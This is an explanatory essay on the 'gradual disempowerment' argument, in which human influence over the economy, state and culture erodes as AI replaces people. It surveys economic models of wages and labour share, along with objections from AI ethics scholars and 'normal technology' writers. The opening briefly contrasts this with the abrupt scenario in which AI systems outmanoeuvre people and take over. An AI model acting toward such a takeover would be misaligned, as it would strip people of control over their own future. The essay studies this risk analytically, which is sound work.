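# How economists, AI ethics scholars and proponents of AI as normal technology received gradual disempowerment

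## The gradual disempowerment argument and the premises its readers dispute

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, with no coordinated seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term in January 2025. It addressed the AI safety community, whose researchers work on keeping advanced AI systems reliable and under human control. They worry most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They usually discuss an abrupt scenario in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people, or turn on them together, and take over. The paper described how the same catastrophe could happen without a takeover. AI systems keep improving, employers, officials and audiences keep choosing them over people, and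 eventually people no longer have the resources or influence to change course.

The idea reached other readers slowly. In May 2025 one of the six authors, the Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud, wrote in the Guardian Weekly that losing control of civilisation "wouldn't require any plots" if AI and robotics simply kept improving (*Will AI make us obsolete?*, Duvenaud 2025). In July the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field, published a shorter version by the same six authors under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It appeared as a position paper, a format in which researchers argue for a view. American television news took up the subject in October 2026, when CBS News ran *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Most of its audience had probably still not heard of the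 idea, twenty-one months after the original paper.

### The six premises

People explicitly influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also tend to serve people without anyone planning it, because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Kulveit and colleagues call this tendency implicit alignment. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, schooled and in work, whichever party holds office.

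In causal order, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper alternative to people in nearly all roles.
2. Competition makes institutions adopt it.
3. Institutions served people largely because they needed them.
4. Votes, laws and property do not hold once that need is gone.
5. Losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.
6. The result is irreversible and existential.

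Kulveit and colleagues also make six claims, but they divide the argument differently. They begin with the present, in which institutions serve people fairly well but are not guaranteed to keep doing so. They also single out a point missing from the causal order, that institutions already reward some conduct that is bad for people and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people ever did.

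Kulveit and colleagues apply the first premise to decision making, art and companionship as well as paid work. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary of Duvenaud's op-ed, mentions some of the evidence for it, including studies in which AI-generated content was indistinguishable from human work and others in which AI doctors got higher ratings than human ones for bedside manner. These studies compare single pieces of output, while a job combines many tasks with responsibility for the result. They don't by themselves show that AI can do a whole job for less money.

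Competition then drives disempowerment even if nobody wants it. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply loses business to firms that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments and cultural production. Duvenaud's op-ed describes how this might look inside a company. Managers freeze hiring because they expect better AI workers next year, and the remaining staff spend more and more of their time accepting suggestions from an AI assistant. In this scenario, the staff could lose most of their influence over the work while still being paid for it.

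The argument centres on its third premise, that institutions served people because they needed them. As Duvenaud said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the premise with taxation. A state that lives on taxes from wages has to keep wage earners productive, and they can bargain for a voice in return. A state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens representation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the closest existing cases, rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other natural resources and so have less need to tax their people. The comparison is reasonable, but it is only partial evidence for the premise, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and no state has yet been able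 to do without its people altogether.

The fourth premise denies that people could rely on the vote, the courts and their savings alone, because explicit influence does not work by itself. Consumers steer production only if they have money to spend, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. In the same interview, Duvenaud gives the example of a population that lives on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Duvenaud suggests that the only way to get ahead would be to campaign for a larger payment to one's own group, and that many citizens would in effect become full-time activists. They would be asking a government that no longer depended on them for revenue. Whether it would ignore them is a political question that the economics of automation does not settle.

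The fifth premise explains why people might fail to stop the process even if they saw it coming. Suppose that voters try to use the state to protect their economic position. Companies that profit from replacing workers have an incentive to influence the state and public opinion in the other direction, and the more they earn the more they can spend on it. AI may at the same time give governments new means of shaping culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. If the loop works as Kulveit and colleagues describe, a safeguard in one domain cannot be relied on to make up for losses in another. (Kulveit has since complained of a "shell game", in which experts on one institution assume that some other institution will provide the protection.)

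Kulveit and colleagues' last premise is that the loss would be global and permanent, which would make the outcome existential rather than just bad. They add that human flourishing takes substantial resources, so people without any power to claim resources might not survive. The *Position* version accordingly lists human extinction among the plausible results. Even if every AI system did exactly what its operator intended, competition between operators could still lead to a world in which most people were not needed. The authors therefore say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient.

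The effect of rejecting a premise depends on which one it is. If AI never becomes cheaper than people across most roles, the process stalls early. If people keep their votes and property after they lose their wages, they may keep their power without working. If the damage can be repaired, disempowerment is still a serious social problem of a familiar kind, but not an existential one.

### A risk without a plan

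Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, though they propose ways to slow or avert it and believe that intervention is still possible. Duvenaud's op-ed gives four steps: track the influence of AI, oversee and regulate it, strengthen people's ability to organise, and learn how to steer civilisation as a whole. The steps become progressively less definite. A statistical office could start on the first now, while the fourth is a research programme that hardly exists.

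The admission is candid, and it also follows from the premises, because if the economy, the state and culture all make one another worse, people have few ways to resist. A reader who finds the conclusion too bleak therefore has good reason to check the premises. Three groups outside the part of AI safety that worries about sudden takeover each object to different ones.

### Where the three groups disagree

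Economists mostly dispute the first and fourth premises. On the first, they tend to ask which tasks AI takes over and what happens to the value of the tasks that remain. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) start with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that looked alike forty years ago and seemed equally likely to disappear with the computer, but then fared differently. They conclude that transformative AI will reshape the value of human expertise and not simply eliminate jobs. But they also think the complete obsolescence of human labour is worth preparing for, so they treat the first premise as one possibility among several. Economists who dispute the fourth premise grant that machines may do most of the work, and ask why people who own capital, or who can vote to tax it, should end up powerless.

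Economists disagree about what AI will do to workers. Anton Korinek has predicted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work, would not be "another Industrial Revolution" from which workers gain in the end. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge his earlier work with Joseph Stiglitz as a forerunner of their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes his remark when describing the view that AI will replace human intellect in many fields and cause mass unemployment. Most economists are less worried than Korinek, though more worried than they used to be. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reports a survey in which most of them expected somewhat faster growth, broadly in line with history, but thought it plausible, though unlikely, that millions of jobs would disappear.

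The second group takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They regard AI as a transformative tool like electricity, which spreads slowly and can stay under human control. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quoted, they object to both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They mainly dispute the second and sixth premises. In a set of slides based on the essay and also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: new methods such as language models, the products that firms build on them, early adoption, and people's later adaptation to the technology. A model can improve quickly while the later stages barely progress. A course page at Aalborg University summarizes the essay in two claims, that the effects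 of AI will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to maintain human control.

Only the claim about institutions directly contradicts Kulveit and colleagues. Their argument has no deadline, so a loss of human influence that took fifty years would still fit it. Slow adoption helps if governments and professions use the time to adapt, but the claim that they will needs its own evidence.

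AI ethics researchers study the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems in use, and the harm these systems already do. They have mostly disputed the claim that gradual disempowerment is a new idea. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe an older complaint against AI safety, the distraction argument, which is that concern with unlikely future catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. That complaint fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because the harm runs through companies and governments. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for its cause in the social system around the machine. Kulveit and colleagues' diagnosis is much closer to the ethics researchers'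 kind, so the stronger complaint became that ethics scholars had been describing this process for years. Kulveit and colleagues do credit some predecessors, including the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had already written about "accumulative" catastrophe built up from many lesser harms.

Saying that the argument is not new does not refute any of its six premises. If ethics scholars did document the early stages of the process before 2025, their findings may support Kulveit and colleagues' factual claims, even if those scholars deserve the credit for describing it first.

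### Direct and indirect responses

Many of these writers never mention the paper. A response is direct if it names the gradual disempowerment argument and disputes it, and indirect if it disputes one of the argument's premises without naming the argument.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), by a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, responds directly to the gradual disempowerment argument. It restates the argument and credits Kulveit and colleagues with bringing society into a debate that had been mostly about technology. It then objects that all their feedback loops make matters worse, and none represents the people who would organise against the change. This objection disputes the fifth premise, and because it addresses the argument as Kulveit and colleagues wrote it, they could answer it point by point.

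Autor and Thompson's essay, by contrast, is an indirect response. It is about the future of expertise, and it bears on gradual disempowerment only because the first premise makes a claim about that future. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against what they call the superintelligence worldview, and much of their argument does not address a slow loss of influence through ordinary institutions.

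The silence between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, at least, has a mundane explanation, which is that they mostly collaborate within their own communities. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that about 83% of co-authorship ties joined researchers within the same community. Their sample leaves out preprints and the 2025 ICML proceedings, so it includes neither version of the Kulveit paper. Still, the finding suggests that an ethics scholar could easily have spent those years without working with anyone who would have passed the paper on.

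Indirect responses need more care than direct ones. If an economist shows, for example, that wages will probably hold up for the next ten years, Kulveit and colleagues could accept the finding and keep their conclusion, unless wages hold up for a reason that would still apply when AI is much better and much cheaper.

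## Whether comparative advantage keeps human labour valuable

The oldest objection to the first premise comes from the theory of international trade. In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The result depends on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than another producer would. Economists apply the same reasoning to people and machines. A chip running an AI doctor cannot run an AI engineer at the same time, so it can make sense to leave some work to people even if AI would do it better.

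According to this objection, people could therefore still be the cheaper choice for some tasks even if AI outperformed them at every task, because their wages can fall.

Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, put this argument to the technologists he knew, most of whom expected AI to make workers obsolete. In a textbook example he borrowed, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still employs one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent making deals. For AI, the scarce resource is compute, the capacity of computer chips to run it. Smith imagined an amount of compute that could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 in the same hour. Using the compute on the patient would forgo the extra $1,000 from engineering, so the human doctor sees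 the patient, even though the AI is five times as good at it.

The example does not cover what happens as compute grows. The first engineering projects may be worth $2,000 each, but the thousandth may be worth less than a medical appointment. AI would then see patients too, and human doctors would have to compete with it on price.

Econlib has applied comparative advantage to radiology. Algorithms can now read chest X-rays better than radiologists, but a radiologist also talks to the patient, coordinates with other clinicians and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment. This is a reasonable account of AI as a tool, but a weaker defence than Smith's because it relies on tasks that the algorithm does not do. Smith's argument should hold even if AI did all of them better.

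### How the price of compute caps wages

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 10 care visits in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one visit. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each visit it makes. The person gives up only one, and so has the comparative advantage in visits.

If ten people spend an hour writing reports while the AI makes visits, together they produce 10 reports and 10 visits. If the people make the visits and the AI writes the reports, they produce 100 reports and the same 10 visits. The extra 90 reports are the gains from trade. Ricardo's theorem guarantees that such gains exist whenever the two producers face different trade-offs, but it does not determine who gets them.

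The person's wage depends on the price of compute. An employer who can buy a visit from an AI will not pay a person more for the same visit. If an hour of AI costs $500, an AI visit costs $50, and a person who makes one visit an hour can earn at most $50 an hour. If the price of compute falls to $20, the most that person can earn is $2. (Writing reports would pay even worse, at 20 cents an hour, so visits are still the right choice.)

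People also need managing, and somebody has to check their work. If that costs $3 an hour, the employer subtracts it from the wage:

| Price of an hour of AI | Cost of one AI visit | Highest hourly wage for a person |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | $47 |
| $130 | $13 | $10 |
| $30 | $3 | $0 |
| $20 | $2 | No job at any wage |

Suppose rent, food and heating cost $10 for every hour worked. Once compute costs less than $130 an hour, the wage no longer covers them, although employers would keep hiring until compute fell to $30 an hour. The person's comparative advantage in visits is the same in every row.

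The theorem of comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but not a living wage. If there is even a small cost to employing people, it doesn't guarantee them a job either. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes a similar point in reply to David Oks, who had used comparative advantage to argue that workers would be fine. The theorem would still hold if people kept an advantage in only a few leftover tasks and earned a fraction of what they earn now.

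Economists have derived the same ceiling for firms in general. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) find that a firm that uses AI would bid for a worker the rental price of an AI copy multiplied by the number of copies the worker can replace. The firm would bid $50 for a person who replaces a tenth of a copy that rents for $500, as in the example above.

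They illustrate the model with an economy of fourteen people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help the others work together. They then add AI that performs as well as the average person working alone. All fourteen people keep their jobs, partly because teams of people with different skills still outperform the AI. But the pay of coders and writers drops from 4.15 to 2.90 times the cost of running one AI copy, and that of coordinators drops from 2.41 to 1.30 times. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast, but they show why employment figures alone are a poor measure of whether AI has weakened workers.

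### The cost of employing people

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud accepts that comparative advantage means there will always be profitable trades between people and machines in principle, but he gives two reasons why employers may not make them. The first is transaction costs, the expense and trouble of arranging and supervising the trade. The second is that people are unreliable. He points out that firms do not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and that the law forbids it anyway. He expects employers to come to see adults in much the same way, so that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would look like letting a child who is visiting a parent's workplace perform it.

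Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, goes further. He expects mass unemployment to take quite a while, but thinks AI could eventually do everything people do for less than it costs to feed them. By then, firms would have rebuilt their factories and offices around AI, and a person in the process would slow it down and introduce errors.

Wiblin's point is about workers who cause more damage or delay than their work is worth, whom no employer would hire at any price of compute. If each human visit led to $60 of mistakes, an employer who could buy an AI visit for $50 would turn down a person who worked for free. A management cost, like the $3 in the example, lowers the wage that an employer will offer but rules out a job only if compute is already cheap. Ricardo's example doesn't cover Wiblin's case, because his countries always had something useful to sell each other.

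*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives some formal support to the reply about transaction costs. It models a job as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can carry out in an unbroken chain, so whether a person does a particular step depends partly on the steps before and after it. However large a person's comparative advantage in a step, there are conditions on the neighbouring steps under which the cheapest arrangement gives it to AI, because breaking the chain to bring a person in can cost more than the person saves.

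This applies to some kinds of work better than others. Processing an insurance claim involves many linked steps, and waiting for a human decision could delay all of them. A care visit is mostly separate from other tasks, so an employer could leave it to a person without redesigning anything else.

AI has transaction costs too. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because context was lost in handoffs and verification failed. In their model, people who are sufficiently better at coordination can earn more than the rental price of an AI that beats them at every productive task. For now, involving a person also often makes a process look more responsible. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes people as verifiers of last resort, because a firm that uses unchecked AI output may be liable for the consequences.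 It also calls this advantage precarious, since AI is getting better at measuring and checking things. Duvenaud's prediction requires liability to shift so that a firm has to justify relying on a human decision rather than an AI one. That could happen, perhaps sooner in surgery than in care work, but it does not follow from AI being cheap.

### Whether abundant compute makes wages worthless

Some of Smith's readers objected that compute would become so cheap that comparative advantage would stop mattering. Smith replied that no amount of abundance could have that effect, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the value of the AI's best alternative use keeps rising "without limit". On this view, the situation in the table's $20 row might never occur.

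Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who studies automation, worked out a formal answer in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025). Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading his paper as a formal version of an old argument about whether a superintelligence would find it worth trading with people, as people might trade with ants.

Restrepo starts from the premises that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and that compute keeps growing without bound. He defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, since computers can control machines, and therapy, though making up for the missing human touch may take a great deal of compute. He also assumes competitive markets, in which everyone earns what they add to output, and constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs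 doubles output.

The wage of a person with a given skill then settles at or below

wage = A × CEU.

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute produces, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replace that person in the most compute-intensive task they can do. If AI also does that task, the wage equals the ceiling. If only people do it, the wage is lower, because otherwise automating the task would be profitable.

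In the basic model, A settles at a positive constant. Restrepo therefore agrees with Smith that wages don't fall to zero, but he finds that they level off while the economy keeps growing. Wages could keep rising in an extension where AI also does scientific research, because each unit of compute then produces more and more output, which raises the value of the compute a worker saves. Even then, nearly all income eventually goes to compute.

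Restrepo also explains why AI would not simply leave people the work in which they have a comparative advantage. If AI wrote all the reports and people made all the visits, the number of reports would grow every year while the number of visits stayed the same. Eventually another visit would be worth far more than another ten reports, and owners of compute would move some of it into visits. This is consistent with Ricardo, whose original example required only one of the two countries to specialise. The larger country can produce both goods, and it then sets the prices. Restrepo expects compute to move into all work essential to growth. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, may stay with people.

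His most encouraging result is that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it, if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. To prove this, he imagines moving a small, representative group of workers into a zone without AGI, where they produce exactly what they did before AGI. Competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers must have been adding at least as much outside the zone as they add inside it, and their wages equal what they add.

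In the care example, this is consistent with a wage of $2. When the price of compute falls from $500 to $20, the cost of everything AI produces falls by the same proportion, so an hour's wage still buys one visit or ten reports. Before AI, an hour's work produced one visit or one report, so the worker has gained. But the worker also needs $10 for rent, food and heating, which need not get cheaper when compute does.

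The result also applies only to workers as a group. Restrepo finds that pay adjusts gradually if compute is the limiting factor, but if compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, pay can drop suddenly when AI takes over the last task in which a skill was scarce.

### Land, energy and the cost of living

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument about the zone fails if production needs other finite resources, because the people inside would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) had already analysed that case in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. Kulveit and colleagues borrow their idea of "worker-replacing" technological change, in which machines stop helping workers and start replacing them.

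In their model, output is Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are added together, a machine is a perfect substitute for a person. Adding machines while capital stays fixed makes labour more plentiful, which lowers the wage. Owners of capital gain exactly what existing labour loses. In the longer run, investors build more capital and the wage can recover.

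Suppose, as a simple example, that there are no machines at first and that capital and labour each earn half of all income. If machines then quadruple the total amount of labour, the wage halves. If capital also quadruples, the wage returns to its original level, but human workers now earn an eighth of national income instead of half.

The recovery depends on investors being able to produce more of everything that labour works with. Nobody can produce more land in the same way. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if production needs a resource in fixed supply, that resource eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and its owners collect the gains. Even workers whose pay holds up can end up worse off if they have to compete for scarce land to live on. (The authors add that governments could tax the owners of such resources and compensate workers without discouraging production.)

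Wages cannot usefully fall below the cost of keeping a worker fed and healthy, because nobody could live on less and stay productive. If an hour's work is worth less than that, Korinek and Stiglitz expect unemployment unless the state steps in. Imas and colleagues get a similar result from the lowest wage that people will accept. If that wage is at least as high as the cost of running an AI copy, and AI beats every combination of human skills, their model contains only firms without people. In one of their simulations, all twelve coders and writers have jobs until AI coordination passes a threshold, and then none do.

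Smith saw this problem in 2024. He wrote that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but this didn't save them when cars arrived, because the land and care they needed became more valuable in other uses. People and AI both need energy, and if the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, people might not be able to afford fuel or even food. Smith thought the difficulty of making chips might prevent this, since chip factories become more expensive for reasons other than energy.

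When he reposted the essay two years later on his blog, Noahpinion, he emphasised that he had claimed only that plentiful, well-paid work was possible. He now saw his argument as a case for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

That is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which AI outcompetes humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Smith trusts governments to step in before then. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would still have enough reason to do so, so here the two sides disagree about the fourth premise rather than the first.

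### Earning a wage without being needed

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero even if wages do not fall. That share cannot exceed the human brain's share of total computing power, counting both brains and computers. Restrepo puts present computer capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁸ operations per second each, the top of his range, come to about 10²⁸, which would be a negligible fraction of the long-run total.

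The limit may be a long way off. By the same figures, computing capacity would have to grow between about 80,000 and 8 million times to match the world's brains. Replacing the work people are paid for might take much less, since an AI doesn't need to simulate a brain to write a report. The second premise could also fail. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if compute stops growing, or if some essential physical work needs too much of it, people keep that work and with it a positive share of income.

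Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in an AGI economy "we would not be missed". Implicit alignment depends on whether institutions need people's work. In Restrepo's limit, every citizen could have a job and earn more than before AGI, and a government could still lose all its tax revenue from wages with little effect on its budget.

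## Whether work that only people can do holds up wages

Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work. Economists who drop that assumption can reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose a home visit needs a care plan, which AI can write, and someone to carry it out, which only a person can do. Ten times as many plans are worth little without more carers, so carers' time becomes scarce and their wages rise. If the whole economy works like this, people stay well paid because production stops without them. Implicit alignment depends on production needing people in this way.

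### How a scarce input ends up with most of the income

Economists usually study the question with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is machine input, including AI, and L is human labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace one input with the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, firms use about σ% more machines per worker. As in Restrepo's model, each input earns what it adds to output, so labour's share of income is

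labour share = 1 / (1 + (K/L)^ρ).

If K and L start out equal, labour gets 50%. Machine input then rises ninefold while labour stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, (K/L)^ρ is 1/9, and the labour share rises to 90%. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½, (K/L)^ρ is 3, and the labour share falls to 25%.

AI complements labour if more of it raises the value of human work, and substitutes for labour if more of it lowers that value. If that value is measured by labour's share of income, the dividing line here is an elasticity of substitution of 1. The hourly wage rises in both cases, to 3.2 times its old level when AI is a complement and to twice its old level when it is a substitute. When AI is a complement, output rises by only 80%, but workers get more than the whole gain because the owners of the machines earn about a third of what they earned before, despite having nine times as many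 machines.

There is some evidence that the real elasticity is low. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a value of 0.3 between tasks. They point out that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are almost always below 1, with recent ones between 0.4 and 0.7, and that these should be an upper bound for the elasticity between tasks. They also note that the share of American private-sector income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

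AI might break that pattern. In a June 2026 interview with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. One rental price is weak evidence about computing's share of income, but it suggests that people can find new uses for compute faster than the supply grows.

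### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks in such an economy weak links, because the scarcest one limits total output. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks earn a share s of national income, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is 2% of the economy, so making it infinitely productive would add about 2% to output with an elasticity σ of 0.5. Infinitely productive AI for half of all paid work would add only 18% with an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple output with an elasticity of 0.75.

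The same reasoning applies within a single job. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), Charles Jones, of Jones and Tonetti, contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. AI that does 75% of a radiologist's tasks can raise the radiologist's pay, because the radiologist still has to do the other 25%. A self-driving car does all of the driver's tasks, so the driver's pay falls.

Weak links can also work against people, for the reason Wiblin gave. Trammell told Patel that once AI is faster and more reliable, a person doing the last tenth of a job could make the whole product worse.

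### What happens when AI takes over the last task

In the ninefold example with an elasticity of 0.5, an hour of human work earns 81 times as much as an hour of machine time. That gap is good for workers, but it also creates a huge incentive to build a machine that can do the human half of the work.

If someone succeeds in making machines as good as people at those tasks too, nine machines and one worker become ten interchangeable units, and the labour share drops from 90% to 10%. The wage returns to its original level, even though output nearly triples. This happens without any change in the elasticity between tasks, which determines how valuable the remaining human tasks are but not whether any will remain.

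Wages can also fall before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation, which leaves people fewer tasks, and investment, which gives the economy more machines. A simplified version of their model, with an elasticity of 0.5 and machines that match people at whatever they can do, gives these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Labour share | Wage (start = 1) |
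|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 9 | 90% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 9 | 10% | 1 |
| 95% | 99 | 22% | 18.5 |
| 100% | 99 | 1% | 1 |

In the third row, the last 5% of tasks don't employ every worker. The rest have to compete with machines at tasks that both can do, so everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. Once there are 99 machines per worker, people are scarce again and wages rise sharply, until machines can do the last tasks too.

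The model assumes that all workers are alike and can move freely to whatever tasks are left. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, bottlenecks become tighter if workers are slow to move. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills, and find that a shrinking group of superstars could earn ever more while most of the workforce loses out. A high labour share would then not mean that most workers were doing well.

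### Which models let AI do everything

Korinek and Suh leave open whether people will run out of tasks that only they can do. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, wages can rise forever. If the limit is what a human brain can compute, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. New occupations don't change this, because Korinek and Suh regard them as new combinations of old mental operations. Prompt engineering, for example, combines writing, reading, judging and deciding whether to try again.

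Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities. If machines can never do some small part of the work, such as sitting up with a dementia patient, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and all income goes to labour. If machines can do all of the work, capital's share rises to 100%. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks that people do approaches zero but never reaches it, and capital's share settles at about 36%, close to its historical level.

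These results show that Kulveit and colleagues' first premise, that AI becomes cheaper than people in nearly all roles, is too weak to support their argument in a weak-link economy. People could lose 97% of tasks and still collect all the income. The argument works only if AI also takes over the last essential tasks, or if too few people can do them.

The premise in this stronger form is false in Jones and Tonetti's first and third possibilities, and in Korinek and Suh's version with unlimited complexity and enough very hard tasks. But each of these cases simply assumes that some task will always require people. Jones and Tonetti include all three possibilities because they cannot determine from the historical data which is right.

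The other models only delay the replacement of human labour. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share of income approaches 100% even if tasks are complements, because machines keep becoming able to do more of them. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), labour's share likewise collapses when automation is complete. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the speed of research depends on how many research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Slow research could delay the invention of machines for the remaining tasks, but it wouldn't mean that only people could ever do them.

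How long the delay lasts is very uncertain. If automation continues as it has across American business, Jones and Tonetti find that their three futures look the same for about 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income explodes before 2060 unless some tasks stay human. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when. If ChatGPT overstated the rate by a factor of two, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people across business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

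Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes the slower view of growth from Charles Jones's essay, but stresses that Jones expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly. A few decades of high wages would be a welcome reprieve from gradual disempowerment, but perhaps a misleading one, because the wage in the table is highest just before machines learn the last tasks.

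### Work that people want from people

People might keep doing some tasks even if AI could do them perfectly, because customers want a person. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff as well as artists, and expects people to spend more on their services as AI makes everything else cheap. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, from the American think tank EIG, presents the same idea as a reason for optimism, while the Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (2026) is less enthusiastic.

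Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. People can eat only so much, so as food became cheap they spent more of their money on other things. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than to changes in relative prices. Richer households already spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

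He also thinks people value a human product partly because others can't have it. In his experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-generated one by only 21%. This is decent evidence about art prints but much weaker evidence about nurses, whom patients may value for reasons unrelated to exclusivity.

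Trammell sets out the best case for this view before arguing against it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines people whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L that of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But with L fixed at 1, the share of spending that goes to human services is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. People eventually have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, while a concert is worth as much as ever.

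The argument's weakness is that it assumes the list of machine-made goods never changes. Trammell suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending stayed close to zero. AI would speed up such inventions. Human services also take time to enjoy, so people can pass up even a free concert for better entertainment at home. And rich people can compete for status by owning the biggest company, which doesn't require hiring anyone once machines can build and run it.

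Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, but claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He points to what billionaires buy now, including handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell replied in the comments that today's rich are a poor guide to spending in a future with new products, just as a rich person in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how Americans spend their money now.

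Imas and Trammell also start from very different figures. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in the categories he means. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in that sector less than 0.6%. Neither figure measures how much extra people would pay for a human when a machine could do the job equally well. People do most of the 50 million jobs at least partly because no machine can do them yet, and the arts figure leaves out care and teaching. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data, and proposed asking customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a person in it.

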